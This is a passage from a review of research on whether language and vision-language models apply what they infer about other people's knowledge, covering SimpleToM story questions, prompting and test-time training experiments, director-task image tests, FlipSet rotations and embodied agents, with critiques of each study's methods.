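Using the average of the two applied scores, the gap is about 63 percentage points for GPT-4o and about 46 for GPT-5. Among the strong models, o1-preview, which reasons before it answers, has the smallest gap, at about 24 points. But reasoning does not guarantee a small gap. GPT-5 also reasons before it answers, and its behaviour score is no better than that of Claude 3 Opus, an older model without this reasoning step. The later o1 model did much worse than o1-preview, and raising its reasoning effort barely changed its scores.

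People do not show the same drop. Gu and colleagues collected human answers to all three questions about 50 of the stories, and accuracy was high on all three. The comparison is rough because it uses only 150 answers, but it suggests that the applied questions are not much harder for people than the explicit ones.

Results for newer models are harder to interpret. *Jev-ToM* (Chung, Chan and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 891 of the SimpleToM questions. GPT-5.6-Luna, at low reasoning effort, got 49.7% of them right, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash got 67.0%. These totals combine all three kinds of question. If the three are equally common and Luna is as good as GPT-5 at the awareness questions, it got only about a quarter of the applied ones right. But these totals are hard to compare with the earlier ones, because GPT-3.5 scored 55.2% on this selection and averaged 24.4% in Gu and colleagues' study.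 The comparison also includes none of the strongest models of late 2026, so it is unclear whether they still have the gap.

### Why a score below 50% is not guessing

A model guessing on 1,147 two-option questions would rarely score outside the range from 47% to 53%. It would get about 573 right, but GPT-4o judged only about 175 of the characters correctly. A model that scores so far below chance must be choosing the wrong option for some consistent reason. The obvious candidate is that it answers from everything it has read, including the mould.

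Scores near 50% are more ambiguous. GPT-4o's 49.5% on behaviour could come from guessing, or from being reliably right about some situations and reliably wrong about others. The second explanation is more likely, because GPT-4o's scores vary a great deal between situations. Llama-3.1-8B's judgments, however, look like guesses. In 33% of stories it predicted the wrong action and then gave the right judgment, and in 17% it did the reverse. These shares are almost exactly what independent answers would produce.

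GPT-3.5 has the lowest behaviour score, but it isn't a good example of an unused ability because its errors seem to start with the awareness question. It usually answered that Mary *would* know about the mould, and someone who believes that should also expect her to report it.

The high awareness scores are hard to interpret because the character is unaware of the problem in every story, so the correct awareness answer is always "no". A model that habitually answers "no" would get a perfect score without understanding anything. This may have happened in practice, since the tiny Llama-3.2-1B scored 91.8% on awareness and the larger Llama-3.2-3B only 62.1%. Gu and colleagues defend the design by pointing out that when a character knows the truth, a correct answer can't show whether the model considered her beliefs or just the facts. That is a good reason not to rely on such stories alone, but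 adding some, such as one in which the can is transparent, would still reveal a model that always says "no".

Chung and colleagues provide separate evidence that errors on these stories are not guesses. They studied Jev, a model built to pick from a list of options and assign each a probability. On SimpleToM questions where Jev gave its chosen option a probability of at least 90%, it was wrong 34.9% of the time. The figure was 1.8% on ToMATO, a set of questions about the thoughts of characters in conversations.

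### Caution, and two meanings of "reasonable"

Developers train models to be careful, and a careful model might prefer any option in which someone reports a danger, whatever that person knows. In one story, Emily carries a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden in it, and her neighbour sees her walking by. GPT-4o predicted that the neighbour would keep away and call animal control, but he doesn't know about the snake and would more likely offer to help her carry the toolbox. The hidden fact in these stories is nearly always a problem, so the cautious option is usually also what a fully informed character would do. Researchers therefore can't determine from the scores alone whether a model is being cautious or failing to use what it can infer about the character's perspective, but they could test this with stories in which the hidden fact is good news.

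The variation between situations is some evidence that caution is not the main cause of wrong predictions. Models predicted behaviour best in stories about healthcare products, where a cautious model should do badly. In one story, a sports therapist praises a recovery cream to an athlete, knowing that it contains a banned substance. The correct prediction is that the athlete will buy it. Gu and colleagues suggest that safety training helps here by making models more alert when health is involved. Alternatively, the answer may be easy to guess because the story mentions what the therapist knows and that he earns a commission. Models that had predicted the purchase later called it unreasonable, so caution may still affect their judgments.

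The judgment question is also ambiguous, because "reasonable" can mean sensible given what Mary knew or right given the facts. A model that uses the second meaning and calls buying the mouldy crisps a mistake may still have taken into account that Mary couldn't see the mould. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave this kind of answer about a man who invites a colleague to play volleyball, unaware that the colleague has an infected spider bite. Its reasoning considered what the man knew, then concluded that he was being unreasonable whether or not he knew about the bite.

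Gu and colleagues tried several other wordings, including "was it wrong" and a choice between "reasonable" and "irresponsible". GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B scored 30% or less on all of them. A simple habit of answering "no" can't explain these scores, because "no" is the correct answer to "was it wrong?" and the incorrect one to "was it reasonable?". But Gu and colleagues didn't ask in any of these wordings whether Mary acted reasonably *given what she knew*, so the ambiguity remains.

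It matters which meaning of "reasonable" a model adopts. Gu and colleagues imagine an AI judge ruling on a woman who packed her husband a lunch with contaminated carrots, which killed him. Courts usually consider what a defendant knew, but a judge that ignored this would convict her. The behaviour question is still a more reliable measure of whether a model uses another person's perspective, because what Mary does next depends on what she knows, however one defines "reasonable".

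Models also judged characters somewhat better in situations with an opaque container, such as a fast-food bag with yogurt in it. These stories resemble a classic psychological test in which a child finds something unexpected in a sweet packet, and the models' training data probably includes many versions of that test. o1-preview was close to perfect on all three questions only for mislabelled containers and healthcare products. Each situation has between 37 and 168 stories. With 37 stories, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 16 points, so small differences between situations could easily be due to chance.

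### Reminders and instructions

If a model can work out what Mary knows but doesn't use it, including that information in the prompt should help. Gu and colleagues tested this by putting the awareness question and the model's own answer before the behaviour or judgment question. They also tried increasingly blunt instructions, either in the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation) or after the question.

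| Help given (behaviour / judgment, %) | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-405B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.5 / 15.3 | 58.2 / 10.0 | 67.0 / 24.9 |
| Reminder of its own awareness answer | 82.8 / 42.2 | 89.5 / 25.8 | 96.9 / 84.1 |
| System prompt: consider everyone's mental state | 47.3 / 14.9 | 64.5 / 9.9 | 68.9 / 27.1 |
| System prompt that also mentions awareness | 68.6 / 20.5 | 83.3 / 15.4 | 88.9 / 52.2 |
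| "Think step by step" | 62.8 / 39.2 | 57.2 / 35.2 | 77.2 / 39.4 |
| Step by step, thinking about awareness | 87.4 / 86.7 | 87.5 / 79.9 | 92.7 / 77.8 |
| The same, plus the reminder | 93.5 / 94.7 | 94.9 / 90.7 | 96.9 / 96.5 |

The reminder removed most of the errors in predicting behaviour. General advice to consider mental states had almost no effect. An instruction to think step by step improved behaviour predictions for two of the models but not for Llama, and it was far more effective with an added sentence about what each person is aware of.

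The snake story shows why. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step without further guidance, it noted that the toolbox held a dangerous snake, inferred that the neighbour would mainly be concerned about safety, and chose animal control again. Its reasoning ran to several sentences but never addressed what the neighbour could know. With the extra sentence about awareness, GPT-4o noted that the neighbour knew nothing about the snake and chose correctly. Extra reasoning therefore moves a model away from its own view only if that reasoning addresses what the other person knows. The simple anchoring account, in which more time means more adjustment, omits this condition.

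Models also differ from people in which hint they need. People in the director task already knew what the director could not see and needed help drawing the conclusion, whereas models often need only to be told what the character knows. This is likely in part because the researchers ask the awareness and behaviour questions separately, so a model answering the behaviour question has not already been asked what Mary knows and may not work it out unless prompted.

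Reminding a model of its answer to the awareness question helps little when that answer is wrong. GPT-3.5 usually got the awareness question wrong, and the reminder raised its behaviour score only from 7.6% to 12.2%. Reminders can also lower a model's score. Llama-3.1-8B's judgment score fell from 54.6% to 27.2%.

A reminder both raises the subject of awareness and supplies an answer. Chung and colleagues separated these effects by testing Jev on 200 behaviour questions from SimpleToM. Jev got 65.0% right without help, 80.5% when the prompt included the awareness question without an answer, and 88.5% when it also included Jev's own answer. When the researchers reversed that answer, Jev still got 75.5% right. So over half of the 23.5-point improvement came from raising the subject of awareness.

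The part that came from the answer did not require insight into the particular story either, because supplying "no" every time led Jev to make exactly the same choices as supplying its own answers. A reminder on SimpleToM nearly always contains the same word, so it can't show that a model is applying something it worked out about Mary. It is uncertain whether this breakdown holds for ordinary language models, because Chung and colleagues ran this experiment only on models of Jev's type. In combined results from SimpleToM and a second set of stories, the bare question helped one of the four other models and slightly hurt three.

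### Missing ability or latent ability

Saxena and colleagues tested whether models are unable to take the step from belief to action or are able to but don't ("latent competence"). They compared several kinds of help on three fairly small models with public weights: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and GPT-oss-20B.

The first method was Gu and colleagues' reminder. The second was an answered example, in which the model read a behaviour question from the same family of scenarios, along with its correct answer, before the real question. The third, test-time training, used the same example to train the model. The researchers added a small set of adjustable weights to the top quarter of the model's layers, trained those weights on the example for three steps, asked the real question, and then reset the weights before the next question.

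Training works by reducing a number called the loss, which is large when the model prefers wrong answers. For a set of *n* answered questions it is:

loss = −(1/n) × Σ log [ exp(s_correct) / Σ exp(s_option) ]

Here *s* is the log-likelihood of an option, the logarithm of the probability that the model would write it as the answer. The inner sum runs over the options of one question, and the outer sum runs over the answered questions. For SimpleToM, *n* is 1. Suppose the correct option, "pay for the crisps", has a log-likelihood of −2 and "report the mould" has −1. The correct option's share is then 27%, and the loss is −log(0.27), or about 1.31. If training brings both options to −1.5, the share rises to 50% and the loss falls to 0.69.

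The researchers also trained the same weights to predict the text of the example story without its answer, to check whether any benefit came from the answer or just from extra exposure to such stories. This barely changed Llama's overall score, which was 51.7%, compared with 51.5% with no training and 54.2% after training on the answer.

| Help given (behaviour / judgment, %) | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B | GPT-oss-20B |
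|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.9 / 26.2 | 50.7 / 74.0 | 69.6 / 3.1 |
| Reminder | 63.2 / 34.0 | 62.0 / 85.4 | 74.8 / 17.6 |
| Answered example | 66.0 / 14.0 | 60.5 / 45.4 | 73.4 / 26.8 |
| Test-time training | 37.1 / 26.4 | 55.0 / 74.5 | 71.4 / 5.3 |
| Reminder and test-time training | 69.7 / 33.7 | 66.4 / 86.4 | 77.3 / 18.7 |

For Llama, the reminder raised the behaviour score from 28.9% to 63.2%, and training added another 6.5 points. Training alone helps little. The answered example improved behaviour about as much as the reminder did, without changing the model's weights, but it lowered Llama's judgment score from 26.2% to 14.0% and Qwen's from 74.0% to 45.4%. An example about what someone will do next evidently doesn't teach a model to judge whether the person was right to do it. An overall score would have hidden the drop in Llama's judgment score, because Llama's overall score rose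 from 51.5% to 59.8%.

The example may also help simply by revealing a pattern in the correct answers, which always describe someone acting as though nothing were wrong. GPT-oss did just as well on behaviour when the example came from an unrelated family of scenarios, and better on judgment (42.2%). It therefore didn't need facts from a similar story, but Saxena and colleagues acknowledge that this experiment doesn't rule out that it learned which kind of answer tends to be correct.

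Recovery of this kind shows that the standard test underestimates what a model can achieve. The model may still have lacked something it needed, since reminders, examples and training all supply something new. Recovery is also weak evidence of how the model will behave in practice, because someone has to know whose awareness matters before they can write the reminder.

A failure to recover is also inconclusive. On Hi-ToM, a set of stories about what one character thinks another believes, test-time training left Qwen's score unchanged at 40.7%, but giving it answered examples raised the score to 60.6%. Someone who tried only the training might have wrongly concluded that Qwen had reached its limit.

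The best evidence for a missing ability comes from DynToM, which tests models on how characters' beliefs, feelings and intentions change over five scenes. Saxena and colleagues gave the models a table with the correct mental states for every scene. Qwen's overall accuracy rose only from 35.7% to 42.2%, Llama's from 19.7% to 22.0%, and GPT-oss's from 13.0% to 14.5%, about what guessing would give. Even with the relevant facts, these models could not work out most of the answers, at least when the facts were in a table.

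The size of the gap also varies between benchmarks. On DynToM, Qwen did 7.3 points better on the applied questions than on the explicit ones. On OpenToM, a set of longer stories about characters moving objects, the gaps ranged from −0.8 to 8.5 points, mainly because the models did poorly on both kinds of question.

Longer training has had mixed results. *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind* (2025) describes models trained on some sets of theory-of-mind questions, with a reward for each correct answer. Their scores on those sets rose, but on OpenToM, which was not used in their training, they scored between 56.9% and 61.8%, compared with 59.2% for the untrained model. On another unfamiliar set, one model's score fell from 27% to 14.5%. *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (2026) reports that after training on OpenToM questions about what one character believes, accuracy on harder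 questions about what one character thinks another believes rose from 45.7% to 74.3%. However, transfer to harder questions within the same benchmark is easier than transfer to a different benchmark. Neither result shows whether training closes the gap between explicit and applied questions.

### One model, two sets of scores

Gu and colleagues and Saxena and colleagues both tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B on SimpleToM without any help, and got quite different results.

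| Model and question | Gu and colleagues | Saxena and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, awareness | 88.1% | 99.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, behaviour | 38.5% | 28.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, judgment | 54.6% | 26.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, awareness | 76.4% | 83.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, behaviour | 25.3% | 50.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, judgment | 23.4% | 74.0% |

The most obvious difference between the studies is the scoring. Gu and colleagues had the model write the letter of its answer. Saxena and colleagues calculated the log-likelihood of each option's full text and counted the highest-scoring option as the model's choice.

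The method tends to favour short options because it scores a phrase by adding up the log-likelihoods of its tokens. None of these is above zero, so an extra token can't raise the total. This gives "reasonable" an advantage over "not reasonable", which should raise judgment scores. Qwen's score rose by about 50 points, but Llama's fell by 28, so a preference for short answers can't be the whole explanation.

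Another possibility is that small models are unreliable at naming letters, which would pull their scores towards 50%. This fits Llama, whose three scores are all further from 50% under Saxena and colleagues' method, but it doesn't fit Qwen. Qwen's behaviour score moved to almost exactly 50%, and its judgment score went from well below 50% to well above it.

Scoring may still explain much of the difference if it affects the two models differently. But the prompts also differed, and Gu and colleagues used a hosted "Turbo" version of Llama. Settling the question would require scoring the same model both ways with everything else held constant, which neither team did.

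In Saxena and colleagues' step-by-step condition, the prompt told the model to reason, but the researchers scored the options immediately, so the model never wrote any reasoning. The small improvement in Llama's behaviour score, from 28.9% to 32.7%, therefore doesn't show whether reasoning helps. GPT-oss's results don't show this either, because it normally reasons before answering but was scored before it could.

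The gap between awareness and behaviour appears under both methods. It is 50 and 71 points for Llama, and 51 and 33 points for Qwen. The judgment results vary much more between the studies. Qwen rates about three-quarters of the characters as blameworthy for acting on what they knew in one study, and about the same proportion as blameless in the other.

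## The director task given to vision-language models

A model reading a short story can tell from a few words that Mary doesn't know about the mould. With a picture, it first has to work out where everyone is and what blocks their line of sight. Vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text, can therefore pick the wrong object either because they lack the spatial ability to judge what the other person sees, or because they judge it correctly and then don't use it. A test that records only the final choice doesn't show which of these happened.

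### A hidden block and three prompts

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind*, gave nine models a simplified director task. Each picture shows three blocks of different sizes and colours on a table, with the director on the far side. An opaque partition hides one block from the director but not from the model. In some scenes, as in the robot-arm example, the hidden block is the largest and the director asks for "the largest block", so the right choice is the medium one. In the others, the hidden block is the smallest and the director asks for the smallest.

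The researchers used twelve scenes and asked about each in three separate prompts:

- Visibility (explicit): which blocks can the director see?
- Move (applied): the director asks for a block by its size. Which block should move?
- Two-step: the visibility question again, followed by the move question.

The models answered with colour names without writing out any reasoning first. Each model answered every prompt three times, and the majority answer counted. The table gives the number of scenes out of 12.

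| Model | Visibility right | Move right | Moved the hidden block | Two-step: visibility right | Two-step: move right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemini-3.0-pro | 12 | 12 | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| claude-opus-4.7 | 11 | 1 | 9 | 8 | 2 |
| gemini-3.5-flash | 10 | 0 | 12 | 11 | 12 |
| gpt-5.4 | 10 | 0 | 12 | 3 | 0 |
| gpt-5.5 | 8 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| claude-sonnet-4.6 | 8 | 0 | 9 | 7 | 10 |
| grok-4.3 | 7 | 0 | 12 | 6 | 6 |
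| qwen-3.5-plus | 6 | 0 | 11 | 8 | 8 |
| kimi-k2.6 | 5 | 0 | 9 | 4 | 4 |
| Average | 71.3% | 12.0% | 77.8% | 63.9% | 59.3% |

Across the nine models, the explicit-to-applied gap averaged 59.3 percentage points, and the models made the egocentric choice in 77.8% of cases. But gemini-3.0-pro got all twelve scenes right in every prompt, while the other eight models together made only one correct move out of 96. Picking blocks at random would have produced about 32 correct moves, so their errors were systematic.

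### What the two-step prompt changes

Asking the models about visibility before each move raised the share of correct moves from 12.0% to 59.3%. Three models went from no correct moves to ten or more, but gpt-5.4 stayed at zero.

For gpt-5.5, grok-4.3, qwen-3.5-plus and kimi-k2.6, the number of correct moves equals the number of correct visibility answers. If the correct moves and correct answers came from the same scenes, which the equal totals suggest but can't prove, these models used the director's view whenever they inferred it correctly, and their remaining errors would have come from misjudging what the director could see.

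claude-opus-4.7 is different. It answered the visibility question correctly in eight scenes and moved the right block in two, so in at least six scenes it had just stated the director's view and did not apply it. gpt-5.4's zero is harder to interpret, because it got only three visibility questions right in the two-step prompt, compared with ten when they came alone. At most three of its twelve wrong moves there can be failures to apply a correct answer. Its results on the separate prompts are better evidence of an unused ability, with ten correct visibility answers and twelve egocentric moves.

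Guo, Ren and colleagues (2026) found in *Asking What a Director Sees Can Change What Vision-Language Models Choose* that the same question about visibility made several models choose the hidden block more often, so the improvement also doesn't show that asking it generally helps.

### Removing the partition and adding a block

Zhang and colleagues ran two control tests to check whether the models could see the blocks properly and understood "largest". They tested seven of the models, leaving out the Kimi and Qwen models, which responded too slowly. In one test they removed the partition, so the director could see every block. In the other they kept the partition but moved the director to the model's side of the table, where the partition hid nothing from view. The right choice in both tests was the largest or smallest block in the picture, and all seven models got at least 11 of 12 scenes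 right.

So the models can compare the blocks and follow the instruction. But a model that ignores the director and always picks the largest block would also pass both tests, so passing them doesn't show that the models took the director's position into account.

The director's new position exposed a weakness in the visibility answers. With no partition, claude-opus-4.7 always answered correctly that the director could see all the blocks. With the partition in place and the director on the model's side, it was right in only seven scenes. It may have answered as if a partition always hides something from the director, wherever the director stands. A model that does this would still do well in the main test, where the partition always hides a block, so high visibility scores there may overstate how well a model works out lines of sight.

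In another test, Zhang and colleagues added a fourth block to see whether the models would make more errors when they had more to keep track of. With three blocks, the six models other than gemini-3.0-pro chose the hidden block 59 times out of 72, and with four they did so 57 times. grok-4.3 improved from no correct moves to three. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the failure is all-or-nothing for each model and doesn't come from strain on something like working memory.

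This conclusion goes too far. The six models made no correct moves with three blocks, so they couldn't do worse with four. Some of the two-step scores had room to fall, and with the fourth block claude-sonnet-4.6 went from ten correct moves to five, gpt-5.5 from ten to nine and claude-opus-4.7 from two to one, while gemini-3.5-flash stayed at twelve. The extra block may have made it harder for some models to apply the director's view after considering it. One block is also a very small addition, so the test provides little evidence about heavier loads such as a long document.

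The fourth block helps explain gemini-3.0-pro's success. With three blocks, the right answer is always the medium one, so a model could get a perfect score by avoiding the largest and smallest. With four, it also has to choose between the two middle blocks. gemini-3.0-pro also got all twelve four-block scenes right, and it correctly picked the largest or smallest block when there was no partition.

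### The comparison with children

Zhang and colleagues say the models' errors are more like children's than adults'. They compare the models' average gap, 0.59, with gaps from earlier human studies, which are about 0.44 for adults, 0.59 for teenagers aged 14 to 17, and 0.72 for children aged 7 to 9. But the difference between adults and teenagers is less than two scenes out of twelve. The nine models' gaps also range from 0 to 0.83, so the average does not describe any particular model.

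Small gaps can also come from low scores. kimi-k2.6's gap of 0.42 is the closest to the adults' gap because the model got only five visibility questions right and no moves. gemini-3.0-pro, with perfect scores, comes closest to a group of autistic adults whose gap was 0.34. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this second match is an artefact of the method.

Comparing how often models and children chose the right object gives a different result. In the study by Dumontheil and colleagues, which supplied the figures for children, every participant answered the visibility questions correctly. The youngest group's gap of 0.72 therefore implies that they chose the right object about 28% of the time. Eight of the nine models did far worse, so they don't resemble any of the age groups.

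The human and model procedures also differ too much for a close comparison. People follow a series of instructions, many of which involve no conflict between the two views, while the models were given one picture of blocks and named a colour. Adults' error rates vary widely between versions of the task, so the age the models seem to match depends on which human experiment is used for comparison.

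Success on this task does not imply a humanlike understanding of other people in general. Zhang and colleagues also asked the models to describe animations in which one triangle coaxes, mocks or deceives another. All nine models, including gemini-3.0-pro, described less intention than adults typically do.

### When the model gets the other view wrong

Many models have trouble even when asked explicitly about another's perspective. Góral, Ziarko and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Recognition*, arranged a toy figure and an object in 144 scenes and asked nine models seven questions about each. Most models identified and counted what was in the picture almost perfectly. GPT-4o, the best of them at taking the figure's view, identified which way the figure was facing with 72.9% accuracy. It was right 87.5% of the time about whether the figure could see the object, but only 59.0% of the time about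 where the object was from the figure's point of view.

The other eight models scored between 38.9% and 59.0% on whether the figure could see the object, where guessing would give 50%. The lowest score is partly due to responses objecting that toy figures can't see. These models could not reliably work out what someone else sees, so if one of them handed a person the wrong object, it would not be failing to use an ability it had.

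Level 2 questions, about how something looks to another person, are harder still. In *Visuospatial Perspective Taking in Multimodal Language Models*, Prunty, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested four OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025 with pictures of a person seen from above and a symbol such as a 6 or 9 on the floor. o3 correctly named the symbol as the person would see it 60% of the time when the person's view was nearly aligned with the model's, 72% when the two views were nearly opposite, and only 33% to 37% at angles in between. This suggests that o3 used a rule such as "turn it upside down", which works from the opposite side but not from an angle.

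The largest study of this kind, *Egocentric Bias in Vision-Language Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), tested 103 models on a set of pictures called FlipSet. Each picture shows a card with a short string of characters on it and a toy monkey on the other side. The model has to choose which of four strings the monkey sees. If the card reads "81" from the camera, the right answer is "18", the string rotated by 180 degrees. The other options are "81", the similar-looking "78" and the unrelated "87". FlipSet has 28 strings, and each model saw every string with the options in 12 different orders.

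The models averaged 9.0%, well below the 25% expected from guessing, and the best scored 33.9%. In 75.9% of their answers, they chose the string as it appeared from the camera's position. The paper's abstract gives this figure as a share of errors, but the categories add up to 100% only if it is a share of all answers, which would make the share of errors about 83%.

Wang and colleagues tested 24 of the models on each component skill separately. The models recognised that the monkey saw something different from the camera 90.4% of the time, but averaged 26.1%, barely better than guessing, when they only had to rotate the string without considering the monkey's view. They scored 10.3% on questions that required both skills. Wang and colleagues argue from these results that models have the component skills but can't combine them. But most of these models lacked one of the two skills, so their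 failures on the full task are not evidence of an unused ability.

A few models could rotate some of the strings. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, for instance, always recognised that the views differed and got 50.5% of the rotations right, but it scored only 33.9% on the full task. Wang and colleagues multiply the two component scores to predict a score of 50.5%, and treat the shortfall as a failure to combine the skills. This calculation ignores lucky guesses. If a model can rotate a fraction *r* of the strings and guesses among four options for the rest, its rotation score is:

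score = r + (1 − r) × 0.25

A score of 0.505 then means that *r* is 0.34. If the model picked the camera's view whenever it couldn't rotate a string for the monkey, it would score 34% on the full task, almost exactly its actual score. For InternVL2.5-38B, another of the better models at rotation, the same calculation predicts 35%, and its actual score was 31.0%. Picking the camera's view is an egocentric error, but here it could result entirely from being unable to rotate the string.

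In one of the paper's examples, a model tries to do this and fails. Given "nod", OpenFlamingo-9B correctly turned the "n" into a "u" and the "d" into a "p" but did not reverse the order of the letters, so it chose "uop" instead of "pou".

The pictures may also have caused some errors. Wang and colleagues describe the card as standing upright, with the monkey facing its back. The monkey would then see a blank page, or a mirror image if the print showed through. The answers are correct only if the card lies flat between the camera and the monkey, as in the usual example of a 6 that looks like a 9.

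### When the text marks what the director cannot see

Removing the spatial problem is one way to find cases where a model can infer another's perspective but doesn't use it. Prunty and colleagues presented a director task on a four-by-four grid as either an image or a text table. The table listed each object and its size and marked cells as blocked if the director could not see them, so the model didn't have to work out lines of sight.

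On the text version, the four models averaged 95.1% accuracy when no hidden object competed with the right one and 42.0% when one did. On the image version, accuracy fell from 74.3% to 29.2%. Having to read an image clearly made the task harder, but accuracy also dropped sharply on the text version.

In this version of the task, the director is also unlikely to have meant a hidden object. The instructions in a sample transcript describe the person making the request as standing behind the grid and never having seen it before. These results come from requests made "from my point of view", which also made clear whose view mattered. Prunty and colleagues did not ask the models what the director could see, so the results can't show a model answering that question correctly and then choosing the wrong object. However, the text had already given the models the relevant fact.

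Prunty and colleagues also tested whether models could reverse left and right. Because the director faces the model across the grid, "the leftmost star from my point of view" is the rightmost star from the model's side. "The topmost star" is the same for both. Combining this with the hidden objects gives four conditions. The table shows results for requests based on position, with the image and text versions combined. The last column follows from the coefficients of the paper's statistical model.

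| Model | Neither difficulty | Hidden object only | Left-right reversal only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 63% | 20% | 1% | 3% |
| GPT-4o | 62% | 15% | 29% | 12% |
| o4-mini | 94% | 39% | 19% | 6% |
| o3 | 97% | 51% | 97% | 25% |

Reversing left and right did not affect o3's accuracy when there was no hidden object to rule out. When there was one, the reversal cut accuracy from 51% to 25%. This is better evidence of a load effect than the fourth block in Zhang and colleagues' test, because o3's scores were high enough to fall.

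Changing "my point of view" to "your point of view" in a request means the model no longer has to reverse left and right. With no hidden objects, o4-mini got 95% of left-right requests correct with "your" and 19% with "my". GPT-4o fell from 57% to 29%, and GPT-4o-mini from 53% to 1%, while o3 scored 97% with either wording. The three models that did worse with "my" often chose an object too far towards their own left or right, which suggests that they followed the request from their own side of the grid.

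Some of these models seem to have lacked the ability to reverse left and right, while another had it but failed to use it. With the pictures of a person seen from above, Prunty and colleagues also asked directly whether the symbol was on the person's left or right. When the person's view was nearly opposite to the model's, o4-mini was correct 80% of the time, so it could usually make the reversal that it failed to make for the director. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini were correct only 19% and 25% of the time, well below the 50% expected from guessing, so they apparently couldn't make the reversal even when asked directly. The comparison is imperfect because the two tasks use different pictures, but it shows that similar errors can have different causes.

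### Agents that can look around and ask

In all these tests, the model had to choose from what it was shown, whereas a robot could walk around the partition or ask which block the person meant. *PerspAct* (Patania, Annese and colleagues, 2025) tested o3-mini in a simulated household, where it had to fetch an object for a director who could not move. The model received written descriptions of what it could see, and it could move, open containers and ask the director questions. One version of the agent chose its actions directly, and the other wrote down its thoughts between actions.

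There were seven scenarios, each with five trials. The table shows how often the agent first picked up the wrong object.

| What the agent sees | What the director sees | Choosing directly | Writing thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both objects, and the director specifies which one | Both objects | 0% | 0% |
| Both objects | Only the right one | 0% | 0% |
| Both objects, with the right one nearer | Both objects | 0% | 0% |
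| Both objects, with the wrong one nearer | Both objects | 100% | 100% |
| Neither object, and no wrong one exists | The right one | 0% | 0% |
| Only the wrong one | Only the right one | 100% | 60% |
| Only the wrong one | Both objects | 100% | 100% |

The second row is the closest to the usual director task, and the agent made no errors in it. But it asked an average of one question per trial, so the director's answers may have helped. In *Who Sees What?*, Annese, Patania and colleagues (2025) reran the scenarios with o3-mini, and the agent picked the right object immediately without asking anything. The prompt in the first study told the agent that the director "only knows what he sees from his location", which may partly explain why it did so much better than most of the models Zhang and colleagues tested. o3-mini also reasons before it answers and did not have to interpret an image.

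Some failures in the table are not failures of perspective-taking. When the director and the agent can both see both objects, the agent can't tell from the director's view which one he means, so it should ask instead of taking the nearer one. When the director sees both objects but the agent sees only the wrong one, Patania and colleagues accept that taking it may be reasonable, since the agent has no sign that another exists.

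The sixth row is the most informative. The agent can see, say, a red tie that the director can't see, and the director asks for a tie. The agent should infer that he means a different one and look for it. The agent correctly ignored the tie hidden from the director when both ties were in view, but usually took it when it was the only one in view.

Annese and colleagues tried to correct this by showing the agent worked examples from the other scenarios. A planning program generated efficient sequences of actions, and o3-mini added the reasoning behind each step. Some examples gave the full route to the object, some showed how to gain useful information, and others compared the best action at each step with its alternatives. None of the examples improved the agent's first picks in the red-tie scenario, which were right 40% of the time without examples and between 0% and 40% with them. The most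 effective type only reduced the average number of questions per trial from 0.91 to 0.83, while the planner's solutions averaged 0.43.

Annese and colleagues conclude that the agent can rule out objects the director can't see but struggles to imagine objects that the agent itself can't see. The fifth row of the table complicates this explanation. When no tie was in view, the agent looked elsewhere or asked, and never picked up the wrong object. So it could search for something out of sight, but often didn't when an object in front of it matched the request. This resembles the stopping rule in the anchoring account.

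## How asking about another's view changes the action that follows

When a model answers an explicit question correctly and then acts wrongly, it seems to have an ability that it doesn't use. That conclusion is justified only if the question doesn't affect the action. Guo and colleagues tested whether it does in October 2026, using a new version of the director task. Asking what the director could see made most of their models more likely to move the block that the director couldn't see.

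Three of the six authors, Kejia Zhang, Youran Sun and Haizhao Yang, had also written the August study with twelve scenes, in which asking about another's view first raised the average share of correct moves.

### The same prompt with and without the question

Guo and colleagues generated 160 pictures of a table with three or four numbered cubes on it. A director faces the model from the far side, and a partition hides the largest cube from the director. The prompt explains that the director can see a block only if nothing stands in the way, and that the model can see every block. It then asks two questions:

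- Visibility: which numbered blocks can the director see?
- Move: the director tells you to "move the largest block". Which number will you move?

The correct block to move is the largest one the director can see. For the comparison, the researchers deleted the visibility question and the space for its answer, and left the rest of the prompt unchanged. Each model answered each version five times per scene, giving 800 replies. All the models reasoned at medium effort before answering.

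| Model | Moved the hidden block: not asked | Asked | Moved the right block: not asked | Asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.5 | 2.0% | 13.8% | 92.9% | 79.9% |
| gpt-5.6-sol | 2.0% | 13.8% | 90.6% | 81.0% |
| gpt-6-sol | 6.5% | 52.5% | 91.1% | 46.8% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 3.6% | 91.9% | 90.8% | 6.4% |
| gpt-5.6-luna | 4.8% | 82.1% | 60.3% | 7.6% |
| gpt-6-luna | 37.3% | 78.3% | 36.0% | 7.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 24.9% | 41.8% | 64.6% | 51.4% |
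| grok-4.6 | 3.0% | 2.4% | 86.3% | 87.9% |
| Muse Glimmer-30B | 20.8% | 20.4% | 56.0% | 55.8% |

Six GPT models chose the hidden block more often when the prompt included the visibility question, with increases ranging from 12 to 88 percentage points, and Qwen's rate rose by 17 points. The question had no detectable effect on grok-4.6 or Muse Glimmer. A seventh GPT model, gpt-6-astra, answered only the version with the question and chose the hidden block in 2 of 800 replies, so the question can have increased this error very little, if at all.

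gpt-5.6-terra shows how misleading the usual test can be. In 83% of its replies, it listed the blocks the director could see correctly and then moved the hidden one, which looks like a clear case of an unused ability. Yet without the visibility question it moved the right block 90.8% of the time. It usually took the director's view into account when nobody had mentioned it, and the test itself produced most of the apparent failure.

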